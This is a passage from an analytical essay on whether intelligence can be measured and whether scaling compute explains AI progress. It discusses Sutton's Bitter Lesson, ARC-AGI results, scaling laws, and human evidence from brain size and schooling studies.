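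*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. That seems right, since few people would say that a surgeon's thirty years of practice contribute nothing to how intelligently she operates.

### Achieving goals, however one learned to

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes success that comes from physical strength or wealth. Otherwise the definition counts ability from any source, including practice, so the slow learner in the card game becomes more intelligent when it improves from 0.8 to 0.9, however many games that took. Compute raises intelligence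 under this definition whenever it helps a system achieve more of its goals.

McCarthy didn't think AI lacked compute. Writing thirty years later, he believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought normal humans might all have the same mental mechanisms and differ mainly in speed and memory, whereas computers had plenty of speed and memory but lacked the mechanisms. When a chess program needed millions of times more calculation than a human player, he took this as proof that its designers didn't understand chess thinking. His definition also didn't include a scale. He denied that computer programs have IQs and wrote of "varying kinds and degrees" of intelligence.

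Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, uses McCarthy's definition of intelligence but disagrees with him about how to get more of it. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he quotes McCarthy approvingly and adds that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. He says that predicting the next token, as language models do, isn't a real goal because the prediction doesn't change the world, and that a system without goals isn't intelligent. On that view, no amount of compute would make a pure next-token predictor more intelligent.

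Patel objected that models trained to solve mathematics problems do have a goal, which is to get the right answer. Sutton granted something like this for mathematics but thought that learning about the physical world was different. His own earlier account of goals supports Patel's objection. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 text in which Sutton asks whether a thermostat has a goal, and proposes that a system has one when it is useful for an observer to describe it that way. A coding program that keeps revising its work until the tests pass meets this definition, because it is useful to describe it as trying to pass the tests.

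A related proposal, *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025), drops the word "intelligence" and evaluates models by generality, meaning expected performance across a broad range of tasks, together with how predictably that performance declines as tasks get harder. The paper compares models' scores on Chollet's benchmark with users' preferences and finds that the models that did better on one often did not do better on the other. Under its measure, as under McCarthy's definition, skill that a developer produced by adding training data counts in full.

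### The rise in ARC-AGI scores

Chollet based a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, on his definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only knowledge that Chollet considers innate in humans, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. Every task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to some tasks doesn't help with others.

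Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 but made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the key innovation was test-time reasoning, in which a model works through many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first frontier models to use it. Without test-time reasoning, even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

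The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it that May, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 92.5% in July 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, four months before GPT-5.6 Sol's score, noted that language models got over 90% on many parts of a popular knowledge test but under 20% on ARC-AGI-2. It concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems were unrelated challenges.

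However, part of the rise may come from training on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent new tasks in the same format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched the numbers in the grids to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. In Chollet's formula, skill rose thirtyfold, but experience also rose, by an unknown amount.

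ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier technical report, calls efficiency fundamental to measuring intelligence, and so the new scores depend on how many actions a player takes. If a strong human finishes a level in 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, so developers can raise the score by using more compute to get more out of each one.

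At the release, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. With the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. ARC Prize ran both with different settings for how much the model reasons:

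| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Going from low to maximum reasoning effort more than tripled Astra's score with the Standard harness but hardly changed it with the other harness, which had better memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort and the better memory beat Astra with maximum effort and the Standard harness by 34 points. The better memory also made the runs cheaper at every setting. If cost is a rough guide to compute, Astra got much higher scores with less compute, so this gain clearly came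 from a good idea. The idea isn't specific to games, because OpenAI already used the same kind of memory in its products.

Memory doesn't explain the whole rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Sol is still far behind Astra. With the Standard harness, Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test, against Astra's 62.7%. That difference comes from the models themselves, and it could reflect more training compute, better training methods or practice on similar games. We can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

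The gains on ARC-AGI came from both scale and new ideas. Years of scaling the older method achieved little on the first version, and test-time reasoning then gave developers a productive new way to use compute. A believer in scaling can fairly reply that test-time reasoning is itself a general method, but this history is hard to reconcile with the view that compute explains nearly all progress.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and concludes that it has surpassed humans in action efficiency. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation says it had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3*, with Chollet as benchmark designer, had said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach.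 Astra's success at small games doesn't settle whether that has changed. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

The game score also leaves out part of the definition behind it. Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, but the score counts only the actions a model takes in the game, not what it learned beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than humans' innate knowledge should not take such a test. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude every model trained on the internet, although human players also bring a lifetime of experience to the games.

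Adding energy use to the definition, which Chollet suggested as an option, would reverse the result. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize estimates that a human player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

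## What the scaling claim says and what supports it

A definition of intelligence doesn't tell engineers how to build more of it. Many people who think the way to do that is to scale up computation got the idea from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton makes four observations about the history of AI. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short run and is satisfying to the researchers. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning. Sutton singles out these two methods because they seem able to use any amount of computation.

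The ultimate reason for the pattern, according to Sutton, is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A research project is usually too short for its members to notice. If they assume that their computers will stay as they are, adding knowledge of the field is one of the few ways left to improve the system. So they make a sensible choice for the next two years and regret it later. (AI companies have since increased their compute much faster than prices have fallen, by spending more. That weakens this part of the argument, because the money could have gone elsewhere.)

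Sutton thinks built-in knowledge and computation conflict in practice, though they don't have to, because time spent on one is taken from the other, researchers become attached to the approach they have worked on, and systems full of special knowledge become too complicated to benefit from general methods.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second. Most researchers in computer chess had been trying to capture how people understand the game. Sutton recalls that they were not good losers, saying that brute force might have won this time but was neither a general strategy nor the way people played. His account understates how much Deep Blue relied on human knowledge. Grandmasters helped its engineers, and the program judged positions by some 8,000 features, many of which people had designed and tuned by hand. The victory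 is therefore better evidence of what massive search adds to human knowledge than of what search can do alone.

Go took another twenty years. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering roughly four billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. Researchers therefore put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned a value function, which estimates from a position who will win, so it could judge a line of play without following it to the end. It improved the function by playing against itself, which provides as many games as computing time allows. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone, without the records of human games that AlphaGo had started from, and won 100 games to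 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

In his interview with Patel, Sutton described AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's earlier backgammon program, but he added that AlphaGo's search also contained an innovation. So even his best example needed a new idea as well as more computation.

In the 1970s, DARPA, the American military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract into their programs. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the sounds a speaker intends. Each state can produce different acoustic signals, with probabilities that a program estimates from recordings. The statistical methods won, and neural networks later did much better with even less built-in knowledge.

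Jelinek, who led IBM's work on speech recognition, drew on this history in his joke about firing linguists. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) quotes the usual wording. Jelinek's own version is "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves", and he traced it to a talk he gave in December 1988 at a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, on evaluating language software. The remark summarizes his field's experience well, but it is not experimental evidence.

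In computer vision, researchers once designed programs to look for edges, simple tube-like shapes or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Modern networks learn their own features, and Sutton says they keep only convolution and a few kinds of invariance. Convolution means applying the same small filter everywhere in a picture, so a network trained to detect an ear in one corner can detect it in any other. This is also human knowledge about images, although of a very general kind. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks calls it "terribly myopic" to praise a method for needing less ingenuity in one place while ignoring the ingenuity it demands elsewhere. A reader replied below the post that both men were right, since learning filters from data had beaten designing them by hand, but researchers still needed better ways to build knowledge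 into a network's structure.

The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions two later studies. One looked at twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and reported "strong adherence" to Sutton's principles, which is mainly evidence about what researchers chose to do. The other is more useful because it compared methods directly. It examined actor-critic algorithms, in which one part of a system picks actions and another estimates how good they are, and found that general techniques for stabilising network training did significantly better than improvements specific to these algorithms. The general techniques were also ideas, but they apply far beyond one field.

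That matches what Sutton wrote, since he objects to building in human knowledge, not to new ideas. He wants researchers to stop building in what they have discovered about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things, which somebody still has to invent. He has since made the point more directly in IBM's *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender acredita que a inteligência de nível humano está mais próxima do que você imagina*, a Portuguese-language article from 2025, where he says that more computation helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs "fundamentally new ideas". His views therefore don't support the claim that AI now needs only more chips.

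The four cases are impressive because the fields are so different, but Sutton chose them after he knew the outcomes. A fair count would include general methods that can use unlimited computation but never achieved much. For example, evolving programs by random mutation has not come close to producing a good translator. "Ultimately" also sets no date, so when hand-built knowledge works better, a believer can always answer that there isn't enough computation yet.

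### Scaling laws

Developers can use scaling laws to estimate how much a larger training run will reduce a model's error, which is one kind of improvement. They can't make such an estimate from Sutton's history. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, and it predicts a model's error from its size, training data and compute.

For language models, the error is usually the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model wasn't trained on.

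In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss fell smoothly as they increased parameters, data or compute. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Design details, such as a network's ratio of depth to width, mattered little by comparison. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

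That advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. It did better on most tests than their earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but much less text, although the two had used about the same compute. Their formula is

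L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first term is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because language is partly unpredictable. The second is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third the penalty for having finite text. For Chinchilla,

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

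With ten times the compute, both N and D can grow by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. This gives 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens and

L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

The reducible part of the loss, the part above 1.69, falls 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower it by the same percentage again, so a hundred times the compute cuts it in half. The total loss falls by less than 4% with the first tenfold increase. The model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 15.5%, and under the formula it can never exceed 18.5%.

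Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI later found mistakes in the fit. For *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), they read the data points off one of the original graphs and saw that the published formula described them poorly. The published margins of error were also implausibly narrow. To justify them, Hoffmann's team would have needed over 600,000 training runs, and had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected formula is

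L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

In the same example, the reducible loss now falls from 0.157 to 0.104, or by 34%. The advice to increase parameters and text about equally still held. In the same year, Porian and colleagues traced most of the disagreement with Kaplan's team to practical matters, such as leaving out the compute used by a network's final layer and using settings that didn't suit small models. So the smooth curve has held up well, but its constants depend on the text, how developers divide it into tokens and how well they train the model.

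### From lower loss to greater ability

People use language models for tasks such as writing software and answering questions. A small fall in a model's loss, its average error, could improve its performance on those tasks a great deal or hardly at all.

As OpenAI trained larger versions of its 2020 model GPT-3, the loss fell smoothly, but arithmetic improved in a jump. The version with 13 billion parameters could add two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the one with 175 billion almost always did so correctly. Nobody could have predicted from a formula for the loss where that jump would come.

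The way we score tasks partly explains why abilities seem to jump as models scale. If a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, it solves 11% of such problems when it gets each step right 80% of the time, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed that many apparent jumps become smooth curves when the scoring gives partial credit. This makes the jumps less mysterious, but the all-or-nothing score still matters to someone who needs a correct answer.

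Developers now often predict such scores in two steps. They first use small models to estimate how the probability a model assigns to a test's correct answers will change with compute. They then use older models to fit an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions a model gets right. Meta's researchers did this for a benchmark of school science questions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They extrapolated over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and underestimated the final model's score only slightly.

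This doesn't work for every test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined earlier experiments and found that scores followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely alter the trend. One difficulty with multiple-choice tests is that the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. If its probability for the right answer rises from 20% to 30%, while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 15% to 35%, it now gets the question wrong even though it has become better at predicting the right answer.

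Developers also now spend much more compute after the first stage of training, rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers. Hoffmann's formula doesn't cover this later training. Combined benchmark scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index are closer to what people mean by ability, but one can't tell from them what caused an improvement.

### The case for the scaling hypothesis

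*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, gives the best-known argument for why practice at predicting text should produce something like general intelligence. It appeared soon after GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do so.

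Gwern distinguishes a weak hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that general intelligence requires the right algorithms for many separate parts, and that compute matters mostly because it helps researchers find them. The strong hypothesis is that a single design is enough if it scales well and is applied uniformly, as the brain's seems to be. On this view, developers can train larger networks on more data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything in the data.

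Gwern argues that a network's largest gains early in training come from learning which letters and words are common, and then from learning grammar. After that, most of its avoidable errors are in places where only knowledge or reasoning would help. For example, in a story where someone leaves ice cream on a radiator and comes back an hour later, thousands of words could grammatically describe what she finds, and predicting the right one requires some idea of what heat does to ice cream. Such words are a small share of all text, so getting them right barely changes the average loss. If he is right, a 4% fall in loss can therefore reflect a large gain in knowledge or reasoning.

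The argument doesn't prove that a network will find the reasoning instead of some shallow shortcut. But it led to a prediction that could easily have failed, and results over the following years supported it. Developers kept enlarging one family of designs, and the models improved at translation, programming and mathematics without a separate theory of each. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon.

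The same article describes prominent doubters. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models alone won't lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". His remark is close to Gwern's weak hypothesis, and it is hard to dismiss because he did as much as anybody to show how much scaling can achieve.

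In 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed compute as a unit of intelligence on his blog, Windows on Theory. He compared it to money. Dollars are a poor measure of wealth across countries and centuries, but within one place and time, someone with more dollars is generally wealthier. He argued that FLOPs are a "local" unit in the same way. Among transformers (the neural-network design behind today's language models), a model trained with more compute is more intelligent, provided that its developers followed best practice in scaling compute and data. He doubted that any scale could rank humans, elephants and GPT-4.

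Barak supports this by looking at where the compute goes. Developers first train a model to predict text, over a trillion or more small adjustments, and then use fewer than a million to turn it into a helpful assistant. He concludes that more than 99.9% of the model's intelligence comes from the first stage, and compares the result to a forklift, which supplies strength but needs a driver. He concedes that the second stage can make a model much more useful. Small, well-tuned models could compete in user ratings with models that had at least ten times the parameters, and so roughly a hundred times the compute. A share of compute is also not quite the same as a share of intelligence, and the 99.9% figure is out of date because the later stages now use much more compute.

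Barak's proposal depends heavily on its condition about best practice. Gopher and Chinchilla received about the same compute, and Chinchilla was clearly the better model. Barak can reply that Gopher's developers hadn't followed best practice, but nobody knew that until Hoffmann's team discovered it. Also, if we measured intelligence in FLOPs, adding compute would increase it by definition, so the scaling claim could not turn out false. Barak notices that his proposal might seem like a tautology. It avoids being one only if we have some other way of telling which model is more intelligent, such as performance on a broad range of tasks. Even then, FLOPs only rank models, since nobody has shown that twice the compute makes a model twice as intelligent.

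### Whether language models are an example of the lesson

Alexander, like most people who cite *The Bitter Lesson*, treats language models as its greatest success. Sutton was less sure when Patel raised the point in September 2025, and called it an interesting question. He said that language models clearly use massive computation, at least up to the limits of the internet, but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would still be an example of the lesson, but as an approach that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

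Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience later. Sutton answered that this was possible in principle but "has always turned out to be bad" in practice, because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

The history of Go doesn't support "always". As Patel points out in his reply the following month, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, AlphaGo began with human games, continued with self-play and became superhuman. AlphaZero never used human games and was better still, which he takes to mean that human data stops helping much at a large enough scale, not that it does harm. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

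Patel also makes the more practical argument that learning by trial and error requires an occasional success. If only one 100-token proof counts as correct, a program that chooses each token at random from 50,000 has about a one in 10⁴⁷⁰ chance of writing it, so it will never receive a reward. After training on human text, the chance may be one in a hundred, which is high enough for the program to learn from rewards. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, similarly argues that Sutton overlooks how much computation we save by inheriting what evolution and culture have already learned. I don't think a purist should resist this point, because saving computation at the start doesn't prevent a general method from using more of it later.

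Patel sees merit in Sutton's position. He restates Sutton's lesson as a recommendation for techniques that use compute effectively and scalably, not for using as much compute as possible. Most of a language model's compute is used to run it for customers, and the model learns nothing from that work. Patel even expects that if language models do reach human-level intelligence first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Another reply, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, is more critical and accuses Sutton of a kind of essentialism in which language models can never do one thing because they lack another, even when people point to examples of them doing it.

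Rogers, a researcher in language processing, agrees with Sutton about the role of human knowledge but draws a different conclusion. Her full post, *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. Sutton's essay concerns the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves a loophole for knowledge that enters through the training data. A chess or Go program can generate its own data, but text has to be written by someone, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers therefore thinks that scaling has increased the field's dependence on handcrafted knowledge, and that for language this dependence is unavoidable.

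Her argument fits some data better than other data. People did not write the text on the internet to teach a machine grammar, and the training program found the patterns without researchers having to know them. That is close to what Sutton asked for when he wrote that our methods should do the discovering. But developers also select text to raise scores on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, and they buy data made to order. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies building practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning.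 This looks very much like domain-specific knowledge, even though it reaches the model through training rather than code.

Sutton later narrowed his objection. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026), he says that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. A model that only generates text lacks the evaluation step. He credits some systems that include this step with "true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaProof, which finds mathematical proofs, and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model. This concedes much of what Patel argued, at least where a program can check the result.

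Synthetic data is training data that a model or simulator produces. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data …* reports that in August 2026 Sutton called relying on it "a big mistake", partly because no one can synthesise other people's minds and any simulation captures only a tiny part of the world. People also have to decide what data to generate, which reintroduces human judgement. Rogers has similar doubts, because synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary but can't supply new facts to put in it. The experimental evidence is mixed. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on their own output, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this doesn't happen if the synthetic data is added to human data instead of replacing it. Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and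 programming, where answers can be checked.

Sutton's own plan is to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast with Sutton and the co-founder of his new company Oak Lab, gives their target as a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton seems less attached to his essay "The Bitter Lesson" than many of its readers. When Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems were doing the research, he replied, "The bitter lesson, who cares about that?" He said it was an observation about seventy years of history and didn't have to apply to the next seventy.

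## Why the first claim does not entail the second

The measurement claim is that people can compare levels of intelligence. The scaling claim is about which input raises the level most for a given amount of money or time, and we can't work that out from the fact that there are levels. Sutton's history of chess, Go, speech and vision is about which methods worked, so a reader could accept all of it and still doubt that intelligence is a quantity. Someone who rejected his whole history could still think that Einstein was smarter than a toddler.

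The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let A be a system's level of ability, m_C the money its developers spend on compute, and m_x the money they spend on some alternative x, such as research on learning algorithms, better data or rules written by experts. The strong scaling claim is then

∂A/∂m_C > ∂A/∂m_x, for every alternative x

The left-hand side is the marginal gain from compute, which is how much A rises per extra dollar if the developers spend slightly more on compute and change nothing else. The right-hand side is the marginal gain from x. The weak scaling claim is only that the left-hand side is above zero. Comparing the gains per month instead of per dollar could give a different result, because a company can schedule a chip delivery but not a breakthrough. The measurement claim is that A is a meaningful quantity. Since that claim isn't about spending, it doesn't imply anything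 about which kind of spending raises A more.

For this comparison, A only has to provide an ordinal scale. Suppose a model scores 20, and another million dollars would raise its score to 22 if spent on compute and to 21 if spent on ideas. If we square every score and divide by ten, 20 becomes 40, 22 becomes 48.4 and 21 becomes 44.1. Compute is still the better investment, as it would be under any rescaling that keeps the order. But the scale must rank the possible results. If the money could buy either a system that is better at mathematics or one that is better at translation, and neither ranks above the other, then there is no best investment.

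### Three ways to get the same scores

Suppose three hypothetical models take five tests, in mathematics, law, coding, translation and chess. The small model scores 10 on every test, the middle one 20 and the large one 30. Every pair of tests correlates perfectly, the first principal component accounts for all the variance, and every model can be ranked against every other. This is about the strongest evidence three systems could provide that intelligence is a measurable quantity.

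The developers could have produced these scores in very different ways:

| | Compute used by the small, middle and large model | Design ideas | Practice material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute world | 1, 10 and 100 units | same for all | same for all |
| Design world | same for all | none, one and two | same for all |
| Tutoring world | same for all | same for all | 1, 2 and 3 packs for each subject |

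In the compute world, the obvious way to get to 40 is to buy more chips. In the design world, the company should probably hire researchers, and as far as anyone there knows, more chips might do nothing. In the tutoring world, it should buy five more packs, one for each subject, plus a medicine pack if it wants the model to learn medicine. The scores are the same in all three worlds, so nobody could use them to choose between these plans.

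The perfect correlations in the tutoring world come from the company's habit of buying the same number of packs for every subject. If the company stops buying chess packs, the chess score will stay at 30 while the others rise to 40. To find out which world they are in, people need a record of what the developers changed. An experiment that changes one input and holds the others fixed would be even better.

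Even the compute world doesn't establish the strong scaling claim. The developers there know that compute works, because it is the only thing they varied. But if the step from 20 to 30 cost them $90 million in chips, a design idea they never looked for might have done the same for $1 million. Similarly, a company's long record of successful scaling is good evidence that compute raises ability, but much weaker evidence that nothing else would have raised it more cheaply.

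### Horsepower

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Alexander describes critics who mocked believers in intelligence as people who thought they could cram horsepower into a car. The analogy is better than he allows, but it counts against only the second claim. Horsepower has a unit (about 746 watts) and a true zero, so we can say that one engine is twice as powerful as another, which nobody can yet say about two minds. But mechanics can't add horsepower directly. They increase it by enlarging the cylinders, fitting a turbocharger or improving the fuel injection.

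Someone who laughs at the idea of cramming in horsepower is objecting to a bad method of increasing it, and has no reason to reject horsepower as a measure. Defending the measure doesn't commit anyone to a method either, even one as simple as building a bigger engine. American car enthusiasts recommend that method with the slogan "there's no replacement for displacement", which is a fair parallel to the scaling claim. Whether the slogan is true depends on the engines available. A modern turbocharged two-litre engine produces more power than many V8s of the 1970s that were more than twice its size.

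### Brain size, schooling and iodine

The claim that intelligence can be measured is best supported in people, yet brain size, the most obvious physical input, is only weakly related to their intelligence. Alexander puts the correlation at about 0.2. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance accounted for, so on his figure brain size accounts for about 4% of the variance in intelligence between people.

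In a large meta-analysis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a slightly higher correlation of 0.24 for healthy participants, or about 6% of the variance. On that estimate, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score about 3.6 IQ points above average. The first study to use brain scans, in 1991, had reported 0.51, and the figure has tended to shrink as the evidence has grown. Because reasonable researchers would combine the studies differently, the team tried all the defensible ways. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of them were no higher than 0.26. The team treats its own estimate as an upper limit because studies that find large effects are more likely to be published. The review *Genetic variation,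 brain, and intelligence differences* cites 0.276 from a single British sample of 18,426 people, which avoids some of the problems of combining studies.

The correlation between brain size and intelligence is small but real, and finer measurements of anatomy don't obviously predict intelligence better. *Intelligence and cortical morphometry* (Lewis, Imani and Tohka, 2024) found that the thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, didn't reliably improve predictions of IQ that already used brain volume. But size isn't the only factor, because men's and women's brains differ substantially in average size while their average intelligence differs very little or not at all.

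It is also unclear how much of the correlation is an effect of brain size. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* uses genetic variants as a natural experiment, since parents pass them on roughly at random. Variants linked to a larger brain cavity went with higher ability. But tests in the opposite direction supported an influence of ability on brain structure. Perhaps brighter children do things that change their brains.

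In any case, nobody can order a larger brain for their child. They can send the child to school. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering about 616,000 people. Simply comparing graduates with people who left school early would be useless, because clever children tend to stay in education longer. The meta-analysis therefore includes only studies that tried to get round this problem, in one of three ways:

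- Some compared people who had the same test score when young but then spent different lengths of time in education. An extra year went with a gain of 1.2 IQ points.
- Others looked at reforms that forced pupils to stay in school longer, which gave 2.1 points a year.
- The rest compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. They gave 5.2 points.

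One of the reforms, in Norway, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, the timing varied between areas essentially at random, and the army later tested the young men. The estimated gain was 3.7 points per year of school. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) used a birthday cutoff to study 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Schooling improved their working memory, reasoning and acquired knowledge, and two years of it had a larger effect than differences in family background or in the genes measured.

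The lowest of these estimates may still be too high. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, point out that a test taken at age ten is a noisy measure of ability at eighteen. Adjusting for the test score therefore removes only part of the head start that future students have, and the rest is mistaken for an effect of university. When they corrected for this in one British dataset, along with a flaw in the adult test, the gain from higher education fell to 0.4 points a year. The effect seemed somewhat stronger in the first two years than later.

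A more basic doubt is whether school raises general ability or only the particular skills tested. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob say they can't tell, because very few of their studies estimated *g*. In the birthday studies, scores rose by 6.2 points on tests of things that schools teach directly and by 3.8 on other tests. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from learning the material, but 3.8 points on the other tests is still a lot. They conclude that education is the most consistent and lasting method yet found for raising intelligence.

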